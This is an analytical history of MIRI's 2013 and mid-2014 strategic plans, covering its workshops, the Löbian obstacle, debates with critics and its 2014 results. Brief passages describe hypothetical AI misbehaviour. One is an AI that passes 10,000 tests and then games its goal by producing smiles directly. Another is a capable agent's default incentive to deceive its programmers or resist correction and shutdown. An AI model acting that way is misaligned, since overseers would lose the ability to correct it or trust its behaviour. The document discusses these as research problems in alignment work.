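# MIRI's mid-2014 strategic plan and how it revised the 2013 strategy

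## MIRI and its strategy of April 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. On 11 June 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, published a strategic plan for the next 6 to 12 months. The plan kept MIRI's April 2013 decision to do less public outreach and more mathematical research, but changed how MIRI would carry it out. MIRI had spent 2013 on inexpensive trials of how to do such research, and in mid-2014 it planned to grow by hiring researchers and raising the money to pay them.

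MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2004, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, working on early ideas for making an advanced AI safe. It then grew, and by 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality. Research continued on a small scale. Its public output from 2000 to 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers.

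By the end of 2012 MIRI had given up most of its other work. The Summit had been its main vehicle for outreach. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, bought it in a deal that closed in December 2012, before MIRI had finished planning its new strategy. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported that most of the money would go into a special fund for AI safety researchers. Rationality training moved to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had its own funding. The institute took its present name soon afterwards.

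### The two decisions and their reasons

That planning took dozens of hours between January and March 2013 and drew on more than 20 outside advisers. In April, MIRI (2013) announced the outcome in a blog post, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI that has humane values and keeps them each time it rewrites itself.

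MIRI gave two reasons for cutting outreach. First, it doubted that more outreach would add much to what the Summits had achieved, though it gave no figures. Second, two groups at elite universities, whose prestige MIRI could not match, were turning to the same work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had recently increased its outreach on the subject, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had attracted wide press coverage in November 2012, was starting to do the same.

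The choice among kinds of research took more argument. MIRI had until then produced three:

- Expository research explains and organises ideas that experts have worked out but that exist only in conversation or in scattered mailing-list archives.
- Strategic research asks how technologies such as AI are likely to develop and which actions now would improve the outcome.
- Friendly AI research is technical work towards a Friendly AI.

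Within Friendly AI research, MIRI separated "philosophy problems" from "math problems". A philosophy problem is so confusing that nobody yet knows how to state it exactly. MIRI's example was the extrapolation of human values, which is roughly working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A math problem can be stated exactly, even if nobody has solved it. MIRI hoped to turn all the philosophy problems into math problems in time, and cited as precedents the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern on rationality (1947), Shannon on information (1948) and Kolmogorov on complexity (1965). These precedents show that such conversions happen, but not how often attempts fail, because failed attempts don't produce famous theorems.

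MIRI valued its past expository work highly. Thousands of people had read the short explanations on its website, and staff sent the papers to dozens of personal contacts each month. But it doubted the value of more exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase", given what already existed and two forthcoming works: a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, and Nick Bostrom's book on machine superintelligence.

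MIRI thought more strategic research would be very valuable if it was good. The staff researcher Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on the economics of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI's improvements to itself feed further improvements. Strategic research would still take only a minority of the research budget, partly because good work was difficult to buy. Very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been clearly written down. MIRI also believed it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory.

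The remaining reason was academic "traction". Strategic papers on AI risk are interdisciplinary and speculative, and they rely on assumptions that other researchers may reject, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A mathematician with the right background can grasp a clearly defined problem quickly and may enjoy working on it without caring whether it is socially important. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. This is weak evidence, because a comment takes an eminent mathematician only a few minutes, and Muehlhauser himself found in his review of the year that exposure to MIRI's problems had led to less independent work than he had hoped. MIRI also cited the difficulty of purchase and the promise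 of traction as its reasons for putting maths problems ahead of philosophy problems.

MIRI planned to produce the mathematics through a series of small workshops, written descriptions of open problems, and visits by research fellows. The workshops were modeled on one in November 2012, where four people developed a probabilistic logic that partly evades Tarski's undefinability theorem, the result that a sufficiently powerful formal language cannot define its own truth. A second workshop, with 12 participants, was in progress when the post appeared. Later ones would probably have four to eight people and cost about $5,000 each.

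MIRI had not committed to hiring: "We may hire new mathematical researchers, but we might not." Money was part of the reason, but MIRI put more weight on what it called Lean Nonprofit principles, which meant testing ideas quickly and cheaply before committing to them. It did not yet know how to produce Friendly AI mathematics efficiently, and it expected to learn more per dollar from a series of workshops with different formats and participants than from paying a researcher's salary.

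### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's example of a maths problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that arises when a system that acts on proofs evaluates whether to build a successor. Yudkowsky brought a draft on it to the April workshop, revised it heavily to reflect progress made there, and published it with Marcello Herreshoff in June 2013 as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent has a decision rule that approves the construction of agents much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

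Suppose an agent has a goal G and reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G. It can now build a successor with more computing power, which would follow the same rule and use the same T. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove in T that whatever the successor does will lead to G. The natural argument runs as follows.

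1. If the successor takes an action b, it has found a proof in T that b leads to G.
2. So T proves that b leads to G.
3. So b leads to G.

The agent cannot take the last step, which requires the principle □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". The principle says that if T proves φ, then φ is true. A person who trusts T will accept this, but T cannot in general prove it, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ.

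*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the ingredients of the short proof: self-referential sentences and three conditions on □. Necessitation means that if T proves φ, it also proves □φ. Axiom K is □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Axiom 4 is □φ → □□φ. Assume T proves □φ → φ, and take a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to □ψ → φ. In effect, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

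1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), so by necessitation and axiom K it proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. Axiom 4 supplies □ψ → □□ψ, which leaves □ψ → □φ.
3. With the assumption □φ → φ, this becomes □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and by necessitation it proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would therefore prove 0 = 1. A consistent agent can take the blocked step only for actions it has already proved, in T, to lead to G. It would have to check in advance everything the successor might do, but an agent builds a more capable successor because it cannot do this itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for the missing ability to trust that a future self will pursue one's goals without predicting exactly what it will do. The agent has the same problem even if it leaves its code unchanged, because its later self also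 reasons in T.

One way around the problem is for each generation to use a weaker theory than the last. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ together with, for every φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent a theory from having such axioms about a weaker one, so an agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can complete the argument about a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. But the hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and has no weaker theory in the chain to pass on, so the designers fix the number of generations when they choose the starting theory. Each rewrite also leaves the system with weaker mathematics than before, even though it is supposed to be improving itself.

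Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described methods that avoid the countdown. One, the "infinite waterfall", uses an endlessly descending chain of theories. Another, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", leaves the theory's index as an unspecified number so that every generation can use the same theory. Participants at the April workshop made progress on this method. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the puzzle as only partly solved. In particular, they had no satisfactory decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities.

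The mathematician Nik Weaver, who sat in on the first day of a MIRI workshop in 2013, took a different approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He added a predicate to the agent's theory for what the agent may properly assert. This lets an agent accept another agent's judgement that a particular action is permitted. Endorsing in advance every judgement the other agent might make is harder, and Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act. This solution also has a drawback, since for a self-modifying machine it could mean a limit on which parts of its code it may rewrite.

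Later work has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results on trusting a successor as of 2019 covered only limited decision procedures, such as aiming for a good-enough outcome instead of the best one.

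Bill Hibbard raised a more basic doubt in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), arguing that AI had recently succeeded because researchers had moved from systems based on logic to systems based on statistical learning. This is a fair criticism of the agents in the 2013 paper, which act on proofs and do not maximise expected utility. It applies less to the underlying question, because a system that learns from data may also have to judge a successor it cannot predict. Still, an answer that applied to other kinds of system would be worth much more than the question alone, and MIRI had no such answer. The obstacle did support the claim about traction, at least in Weaver's case, since a logician could find it interesting as logic.

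### The dispute over strategic research

The sharpest published challenge to MIRI's priorities came from Wei Dai, who had taken part in MIRI's 2010 decision theory workshop and had done much of the later work in that field. By November 2012 Dai had posted *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane* on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of MIRI's audience gathered. Dai worried that even studying whether Friendly AI was feasible could be dangerous. The researchers might overrate their abilities, grow attached to their status, or refuse to write off years of work. If the team decided to give up, some members might reject the decision and leave to build their own AI, taking the dangerous knowledge with them.

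Muehlhauser answered in the comments, where the discussion was under way on 2 September 2013. He wrote that MIRI was still years from recruiting a team to build anything, and that meanwhile it seemed useful to direct very able young people towards concrete problems in Friendly AI theory, strategy and effective altruism. Dai agreed about strategy and effective altruism but pointed out that all the workshops were on theory. Dai argued that people who came for the theory might drift into making AI more capable, either because a problem interested them or because solving it required a capability nobody had yet built. That would bring powerful AI closer and leave less time for other measures. Strategy had too few talented people and, as far as Dai could see, carried no comparable risk, so Dai asked why MIRI was making "almost no efforts" to attract more.

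Muehlhauser rejected the description. He had written strategic analyses and interviewed experts, MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and most of its publications were about strategy. He also expected to learn strategically important things by attempting the mathematics: how hard the problem was, what sort of researcher it needed, how much of it outsiders could do, and which parts should stay secret. When Dai asked what the work had taught him, he replied "Very little so far," since MIRI had only just started.

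They also disagreed about what was hard to buy. Dai found it fairly easy to write strategic posts that readers valued, and thought that a public debate should not have to wait for insiders to publish. Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of the ideas in Dai's posts, along with many others they had not written down. He wrote that MIRI's strategy meetings quickly turned to unpublished arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for more than five years. He had tried many ways of getting those two to write the arguments up, and more pay would not have made them write faster. He called this a shortage of exposition, not of strategic research. Dai then quoted the April post, in which Muehlhauser had described further exposition as being of doubtful value while also complaining that nobody had written up the existing analysis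 clearly. Muehlhauser conceded the point and added the words "of the kind we can easily purchase" to the post.

That fixed the wording but did not answer Dai's main objection. Academic traction is a benefit only if it is good for more academics to work on Friendly AI mathematics, and Dai had seen no convincing argument that it is. Dai thus showed that one of MIRI's chief reasons for preferring mathematics assumed the point in dispute. Muehlhauser deferred the question to an in-person meeting with Dai and Yudkowsky, though he showed in the written exchange that MIRI was doing more work on strategy than Dai had noticed.

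Part of the difficulty was that MIRI's leaders held somewhat different views. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky reasoned that civilisation was not dealing with AI friendliness and probably would not, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should ever try to build a Friendly AI, and valued the research largely for the people it attracted and the information it yielded. Dai's warnings about an overconfident team apply fully to Yudkowsky's view and less to Muehlhauser's, though the risk of speeding up AI remains.

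In 2025 Dai returned to the subject in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, arguing that the plan of around 2013 was bad even given what people knew then. In Dai's view, a small team could not have become confident enough that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would either never have dared to launch its AI or have launched it recklessly. Success would have given a few people world-altering power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. Dai also argued that the ambition had predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

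One commenter replied that Dai had given reasons to think the plan was bad, which its supporters had always granted, and that he needed to show that some alternative was better. The commenter also suspected that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had done more to draw in competitors than any attempt to build a Friendly AI. If so, that part of Dai's criticism applies to the outreach that MIRI cut in 2013, not to the mathematics that replaced it. Another commenter, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, doubted that building a Friendly AI had been the central plan, and instead remembered an effort to make technical progress, grow a public research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers.

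## The June 2014 plan and the evidence behind it

Fourteen months after the April post, Muehlhauser wrote that events had made him more confident in MIRI's direction. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) he described three shifts as continuing the course set in 2013:

- MIRI would do less public outreach. It would leave most of that work to FHI, CSER, the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell, and others such as James Barrat, author of a popular book on AI risk.
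- It would finish a few pending projects in strategic research and then cut back, leaving most of the rest to FHI, and to CSER and FLI if they hired researchers.
- It would put more into its technical research on Friendly AI (FAI).

MIRI had three goals for the next 6 to 12 months: to produce more FAI research, recruit more FAI researchers, and raise the money for both.

| | April 2013 | June 2014 |
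|---|---|---|
| Public outreach | Much less than before | Less again |
| Strategic research | A minority of the research budget | A few unfinished projects, then less |
| Hiring researchers | Optional | A top goal |
| Research workshops | Small and cheap, with many newcomers | Mostly or only "veterans" |
| General approach | Cheap trials before commitment | Scaling up |
| Fundraising | No target in the strategy post | $1.7 million, as a "stretch" goal |

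MIRI changed its workshops because it had found that newcomers struggled to contribute to research at them without better tutorials and more time with the problems. It would now reserve research workshops for people who had followed the work for a long time. It would also invite individual researchers for a few days to work on problems they already knew, and give its own researchers time to think. In a March 2014 talk, Muehlhauser had described the veterans-only workshop planned for May as an experiment, but by June it was the model for later workshops.

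Newcomers would instead get a published overview of the technical agenda and tutorials in many cities. MIRI also planned a book edition of Yudkowsky's Sequences, because the people who had contributed most to FAI research had read them. It would keep funding SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students, and MIRIx, its scheme for independently organised workshops. Muehlhauser was considering cash prizes, advertisements in journals for mathematicians and computer scientists, and collaborations with UC Berkeley. MIRI had already improved its job offer.

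Most of these activities would also help create a research field outside MIRI. Where the two aims conflicted sharply, recruiting came first. Muehlhauser reasoned that people do FAI research best as a full-time career with few distractions, and that only MIRI offered such jobs.

The fundraising target covered March 2014 to March 2015, and MIRI acknowledged a substantial chance of missing it. The target was close to the previous year's income, which was about $1.66 million by adding up the listed items, but $525,000 of that income was a single gift of the cryptocurrency XRP from Jed McCaleb. Without another such gift, MIRI would have to raise about 50% more from everyone else than it had the year before. An online giving day in May 2014 had brought in about $110,000 in donations and $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. Muehlhauser expected little from grants that year and was not optimistic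 about corporate sponsors, since MIRI's work had little near-term commercial relevance.

### "Tested and validated"

Muehlhauser gave three reasons for MIRI to grow. First, he considered the agenda "highly tractable", because MIRI had made progress on many fronts and did not think it was close to running out of work for additional researchers. Second, FHI, CSER and FLI had done well at outreach, partly because of their university ties and impressive advisory boards. Third, MIRI had heard that this outreach, along with Russell's conversations at conferences, was leading AI researchers to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it. He concluded that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to scale.

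Muehlhauser's review of 2013, published in five parts between December 2013 and spring 2014, is the fullest record of that test. MIRI had announced the mid-2014 plan as the sixth part of the series.

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The April workshop lasted three weeks, though only five of its 12 participants stayed throughout. Participants tried as many problems as they could to find out which were tractable and who was good at them. Three lines of work advanced most: the probabilistic logic from November 2012, Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, and Patrick LaVictoire's work on "robust cooperation" between programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. The other four workshops each lasted a week, with 8 to 13 participants and narrower topics.

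The main result from July illustrates what counted as progress. It concerns a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and whose confidence in any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this check" rises towards certainty. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, participants proved that such a system can end up giving probability zero to true statements one level more complex, of the form "for every number there is another that passes some check together with it". The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart has this form. The result constrains how a machine could learn mathematics from examples, but it is far from a design for a safe machine.

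Altogether 35 researchers attended, and seven more people visited for the first day of a workshop. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications for future workshops. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop in 2013. About half of those 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. First-time participants rated how happy they were to have come at a median of 8.5 out of 10.

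The workshops had clearly worked as a way of finding people to hire. Muehlhauser expected to hire two participants and did so in March 2014. According to the LessWrong announcement, *One medical expansion of MIRI*, Fallenstein had attended four workshops, and Nate Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for the December workshop. MIRI had ended 2013 with five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher, so the two hires tripled its research staff.

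The evidence on research output is weaker. The December workshop produced seven technical reports, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) described as brief. Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so participants had tried to write up their work in "quick and somewhat dirty form" during the workshop and the days just after it. Some of the apparent rise in output therefore came from faster writing. Muehlhauser's overall measure was his impression that MIRI had made about as much public progress on FAI in 2013 as in 2000–2012 combined, which was a low bar. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013.

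The review also contains admissions that cast doubt on the word "tested". The workshops were supposed to be cheap experiments, but MIRI's executives spent so much time improving payroll, databases and other operations that they made little progress on metrics or systematic experiments until very late in the year. MIRI had no decent quantitative measure of what it cared about. It varied the length, size and topic of the workshops, but Muehlhauser compared their results by impression, for example when he judged that the July workshop had yielded less progress per day than the April one. MIRI also had not stated in April what outcome would count against the new focus.

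Other problems concerned the people MIRI reached. The participants' independent follow-up work had fallen short of Muehlhauser's hopes. They were almost all under 30 and had published little. Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD, and three held a faculty post at assistant professor level or above. The leading researchers MIRI wanted as collaborators most often complained to Muehlhauser that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow with the effort they were willing to spend.

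After a year of workshops, Muehlhauser also doubted one advantage he had claimed for mathematics, that people could work on it without caring about AI. In a January conversation (MIRI 2014), he said that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on closely related questions and produce nothing useful to FAI theory. He said that by far the most novel progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. This helps to explain why the June plan put recruiting before field-building, since MIRI could choose its staff for their motivation. It also makes academics' interest weaker evidence, because many of them would presumably take up the agenda for the mathematics alone.

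### Departures from the reviews

Parts of the plan also differ from what Muehlhauser had proposed months earlier. In the review's outreach section, MIRI distinguished direct outreach, which presents its mission to the public, from indirect outreach, which spreads related ideas such as rationality and effective altruism. Muehlhauser had seen no specific evidence that most of the general talks on AI risk in 2013 had advanced the mission, beyond keeping MIRI in touch with existing supporters. Indirect outreach had done better. He usually asked people how they had found MIRI when they first did something useful for it, and the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about scientific reasoning, followed by the Sequences. He therefore expected MIRI to do more indirect outreach in 2014, with more chapters of the Harry Potter story, more free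 paperbacks and an ebook of the Sequences.

In June he wrote simply that MIRI would decrease its public outreach. Of the three indirect projects, only the Sequences book appears in the plan, as a recruiting tool. The donor data are some evidence against this decision. MIRI had asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first encountered it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 had come through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through the Harry Potter story. MIRI was thus planning to fund its growth largely with donations from people its own popular writing had attracted. FHI and CSER could take over warning the public about AI, but it is less clear that they would bring MIRI new donors. The technical focus did help with existing donors, about half of whom mentioned that they were excited about it.

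MIRI also changed its approach to strategic and expository research. Between July and December 2013 it published 16 interviews with outside experts. Each took a few hours of staff time, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short analysis and up to 60 for a long one. Muehlhauser thought interviews so efficient that MIRI planned to publish four or more a month in 2014. This started well, with at least nine listed in MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014), from March. In April 2013 Muehlhauser had doubted the value of more exposition, but he had since decided that it was worth more per hour than new strategic research, because MIRI and FHI had a large backlog of finished analysis that nobody had explained clearly.

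Muehlhauser left interviews and this backlog out of the June plan, and he offered no new evidence that either had become less worthwhile. The plan is short, so he may have omitted work he still meant to do. But he most likely cut strategic work because he wanted the time and money for hiring, a choice about priorities that the results of 2013 did not require.

### The October 2013 conversation

MIRI had also heard serious objections to its research. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral biophysics researcher there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited transcript. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was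 bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. He asked whether MIRI should aim to build its own Friendly AI or to produce research that anyone could use, whether work on its technical problems was likely to be valuable in either case, and whether it was engaging the right community.

On the last of these, Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and thought Muehlhauser had oversimplified in arguing that technical work attracts exceptionally intelligent people. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for any team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and that MIRI should try to make it a field like string theory, starting with academics who worked on AI. Yudkowsky would have found this more attractive if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building a general AI years earlier. He also believed that stating a problem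 precisely was at least half of solving it, and that MIRI had to do this before it could hand the rest to others. Amodei expected a clear description in English and a good argument for the problem's importance to be enough. Muehlhauser replied that he already spent much of his time trying to engage academics, and suspected that the disagreement was mainly about which academics to engage.

MIRI's evidence is most relevant to this dispute. The workshops showed that some mathematicians could make progress on MIRI's research problems, and the reports of AI researchers asking for an agenda suggested that Karnofsky was right to expect interest from that field. But MIRI leaned towards the small, specially trained team that Karnofsky thought had no chance, because it put recruiting first.

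The visitors also questioned whether developers had to build safety in from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later developers could add it, and that building it in from the start would need the least technical work but much more outreach. Amodei gave the example of learned perceptual systems, which classify images in ways that nobody fully understands. He doubted that an AI containing such a system would necessarily be dangerous, since the AI might well understand the system's limits. He asked whether, if Google released a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, one could put it into a Friendly AI.

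Yudkowsky was mostly content with that, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the component only formed beliefs about the world. He worried more about components that choose actions, especially when those actions include rewriting the AI itself. A system can notice a wrong belief when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal. His example was an AI that at first makes people happy because it has no other way to make them smile. After behaving well in 10,000 tests, it becomes able to produce smiles directly and stops making people happy.

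Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a crude model of people would hardly work at all. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but that its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. Steinhardt responded that the world changes constantly, so any capable system would need to cope with change long before it was superintelligent. Muehlhauser compared the task to building a Mars probe, for which engineers combine testing, redundancy and proofs about particular parts, and said that a superintelligence would need much more of all three.

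The plan's three grounds could not settle this argument, because the workshops had studied logic, probability and decision theory, not systems that learn from data. In his March 2014 talk, Muehlhauser reported that the safety engineers he had been speaking to, who write software for trains and aircraft, thought that high safety standards required building a system for safety from the ground up. Almost none of them were thinking about more advanced AI, so their opinion is only modest support for MIRI's view. He had gathered this evidence by talking with outside experts, which the June plan does not include.

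Steinhardt's remaining doubt was about reflection, meaning a system's reasoning about itself. He did not agree that AI researchers generally recognised it as an important problem. This disagreement mattered to MIRI because it had devoted much of three workshops to reflection and the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky replied that the obstacle was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that a real AI might never run into it. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start work on reflection.

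MIRI had picked the Löbian obstacle partly because people could make progress on it. That is a reasonable way to choose a first problem, but it means their progress is little evidence about whether vaguer problems, such as giving an AI the right values, are tractable. Steinhardt was much more excited about one of these vaguer problems, how an AI could acquire a goal that it does not know at the outset, but Yudkowsky had no way to state it as precisely as the Löbian obstacle.

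Late in the meeting, Karnofsky listed the main questions again and said they had not discussed at all whether MIRI's research agenda was a good one. The participants spent much of the remaining time on how to design an AI that would let people press its shutdown button. Steinhardt thought the hard version of this problem depended on other problems that should come first. The summary MIRI (2014) published in January listed twelve disagreements, none directly about whether MIRI had picked the right problems.

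The two sides had not come much closer by then. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky said he and MIRI did not "see eye to eye on AI", though he thought existential risks in general were probably neglected and might direct money to them. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in their January conversation that decision theory was unlikely to be relevant to AI safety. He favoured work on turning people's intuitive requirements for a system into formal specifications, and on more flexible methods of checking that programs meet them. Muehlhauser thought program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, might be more useful than decision theory, but was not sure.

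As far as the plan shows, the AI researchers asking for a technical agenda in 2014 had not yet seen MIRI's. Steinhardt already knew a good deal about it and thought AI safety was an important problem, but preferred to work on something else.

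## What MIRI did between June 2014 and early 2015

Muehlhauser reported on the year in MIRI's *2014 in review*, published in March 2015. He considered the field "much larger and healthier" than at the start of 2014, though MIRI's research programme had grown less than he had intended. His totals cover the whole calendar year, so they include work from before June. The table compares the plan's promises with the results reported in the review and in MIRI's other announcements.

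| Promise in June 2014 | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More technical research | 14 papers and reports, against 10 in 2013 | 2014 |
| Research workshops for veterans | None in 2014 after the plan | The year's only workshop was in May |
| Visits by individual researchers | Eight visitors | 2014 |
| Overview of the technical agenda | MIRI released it | December 2014 |
| More research staff | One new researcher, and a second due in August 2015 | March 2015 |
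| Tutorials in many cities | No trace of a tour; introductory workshops came later | From May 2015 |
| Book edition of the Sequences | MIRI released an ebook | March 2015 |
| Support for SPARC | MIRI co-sponsored the camp | 2014 |
| Support for MIRIx | Growth from 10 groups to 14 | August 2014 to March 2015 |
| Cash prizes (possible) | No trace | – |
| Journal advertisements (possible) | No trace | – |
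| Collaboration with UC Berkeley (under discussion) | No trace, apart from a public talk there | September 2014 |
| $1.7 million in donations | About $1.24 million | Calendar 2014 |
| A director of development | MIRI advertised the post; no trace of a hire | – |
| Less public outreach | MIRI did less | 2014 |
| Less strategic research | Far fewer interviews after June, but no clear fall in analyses | 2014 |

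MIRI's newsletters were mostly brief notices and links, so the lack of any mention in them is weak evidence that something small, such as an advertisement, didn't happen. It is better evidence that a lecture tour didn't happen.

### Research output

The rise from 10 papers and reports to 14 understates the change, because seven of the 2013 reports were the unusually short ones from the December workshop. MIRI also excluded a few papers from the 2014 count because it did not announce them until 2015. On the other hand, one of the 14 was a series of blog posts.

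Much of this work came before the plan or long after it. Six of the papers come early in Muehlhauser's roughly chronological list, before "Corrigibility", which addresses the shutdown-button problem that took up much of the October 2013 meeting. In MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), an appeal to donors from the start of December, Muehlhauser listed only "Corrigibility" and one other technical work on Friendly AI since the summer. Five more papers apparently followed that month. One of them presented the July 2013 workshop's result on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, so the count partly measures how fast MIRI was clearing its backlog.

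Workshops for veterans were the first research method in the plan, but MIRI held none in the rest of 2014. The year's only research workshop was in May (3–11 May, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Muehlhauser explained that MIRI wanted to give its staff time to write up existing results and to concentrate on recruiting. MIRI still invited individuals to Berkeley for days or weeks at a time. The year's eight visitors included Nik Weaver, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Demski and Garrabrant later wrote *Embedded Agency* as MIRI researchers.

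### The technical agenda

The plan's most important promise to people outside MIRI was an overview of the technical agenda, because AI researchers were reportedly asking for one. Muehlhauser reported in *MIRI's October Newsletter* (2014) that the overview was in late draft by the end of September. MIRI released it in December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein. Six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography accompanied it, according to *MIRI's technical agenda*, the LessWrong post that announced the last of these documents.

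MIRI had previously written of Friendly AI. Soares and Fallenstein instead wrote of "aligned" systems, meaning systems smarter than people that reliably pursue beneficial goals. They divided the task into three challenges and selected six research topics.

Four topics concerned how to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has:

- Realistic world-models. Standard theories of learning place the agent outside the world it studies. A real machine is part of that world and has to reason about an environment that contains it.
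- Decision theory. An agent compares actions by asking what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will in fact take only one of them, and the assumption that it takes another is logically impossible. The agent still needs a sound way to reason from that assumption.
- Logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine can know a program's code without knowing its output, and no equally principled theory covered that kind of uncertainty.
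- Vingean reflection, or trust in an unpredictable successor, including the Löbian obstacle.

The fifth topic was tolerance of the designers' mistakes. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so by default a very capable agent would have an incentive to deceive its programmers or resist correction. The sixth was value learning, or how a machine could learn values that its designers cannot write down.

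Four of the six topics fell under the first challenge because Soares and Fallenstein found the most tractable questions there. MIRI had also picked the Löbian obstacle for its tractability, so the number of topics under each challenge is little evidence of which problems matter most for safety. The agenda now included Steinhardt's preferred problem, under value learning, but as one topic of six. Soares and Fallenstein argued that theory was needed because designers must understand why their confidence in a system is justified, not just see that it seems to behave well.

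The agenda reached the audience MIRI wanted. In a post collected in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, Soares wrote that MIRI had compiled it for a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and that the research priorities document from that conference cites it extensively. These citations do not show that anyone took up the problems. In May 2015 MIRI helped organise a conference on decision theory at Cambridge, which CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* describes as bringing together philosophers and computer scientists. MIRI highlighted five conference talks on issues from its agenda, three by its staff, one by a research associate and one by someone who had attended its workshops.

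Slightly better evidence came in July 2015, when FLI funded two outside researchers to work with MIRI staff. Owain Evans at FHI received $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from their imperfect choices, and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to study self-reference in a theorem prover.

### Recruiting

MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. Two of the three new researchers, Fallenstein and Soares, joined in April 2014, before the plan. Only Patrick LaVictoire started in the nine months after it. He had worked with MIRI since the 2013 workshops and visited for several weeks in January 2015. By the end of May 2015, Jessica Taylor had accepted a job starting in August, and Soares was about to leave full-time research to succeed Muehlhauser as executive director.

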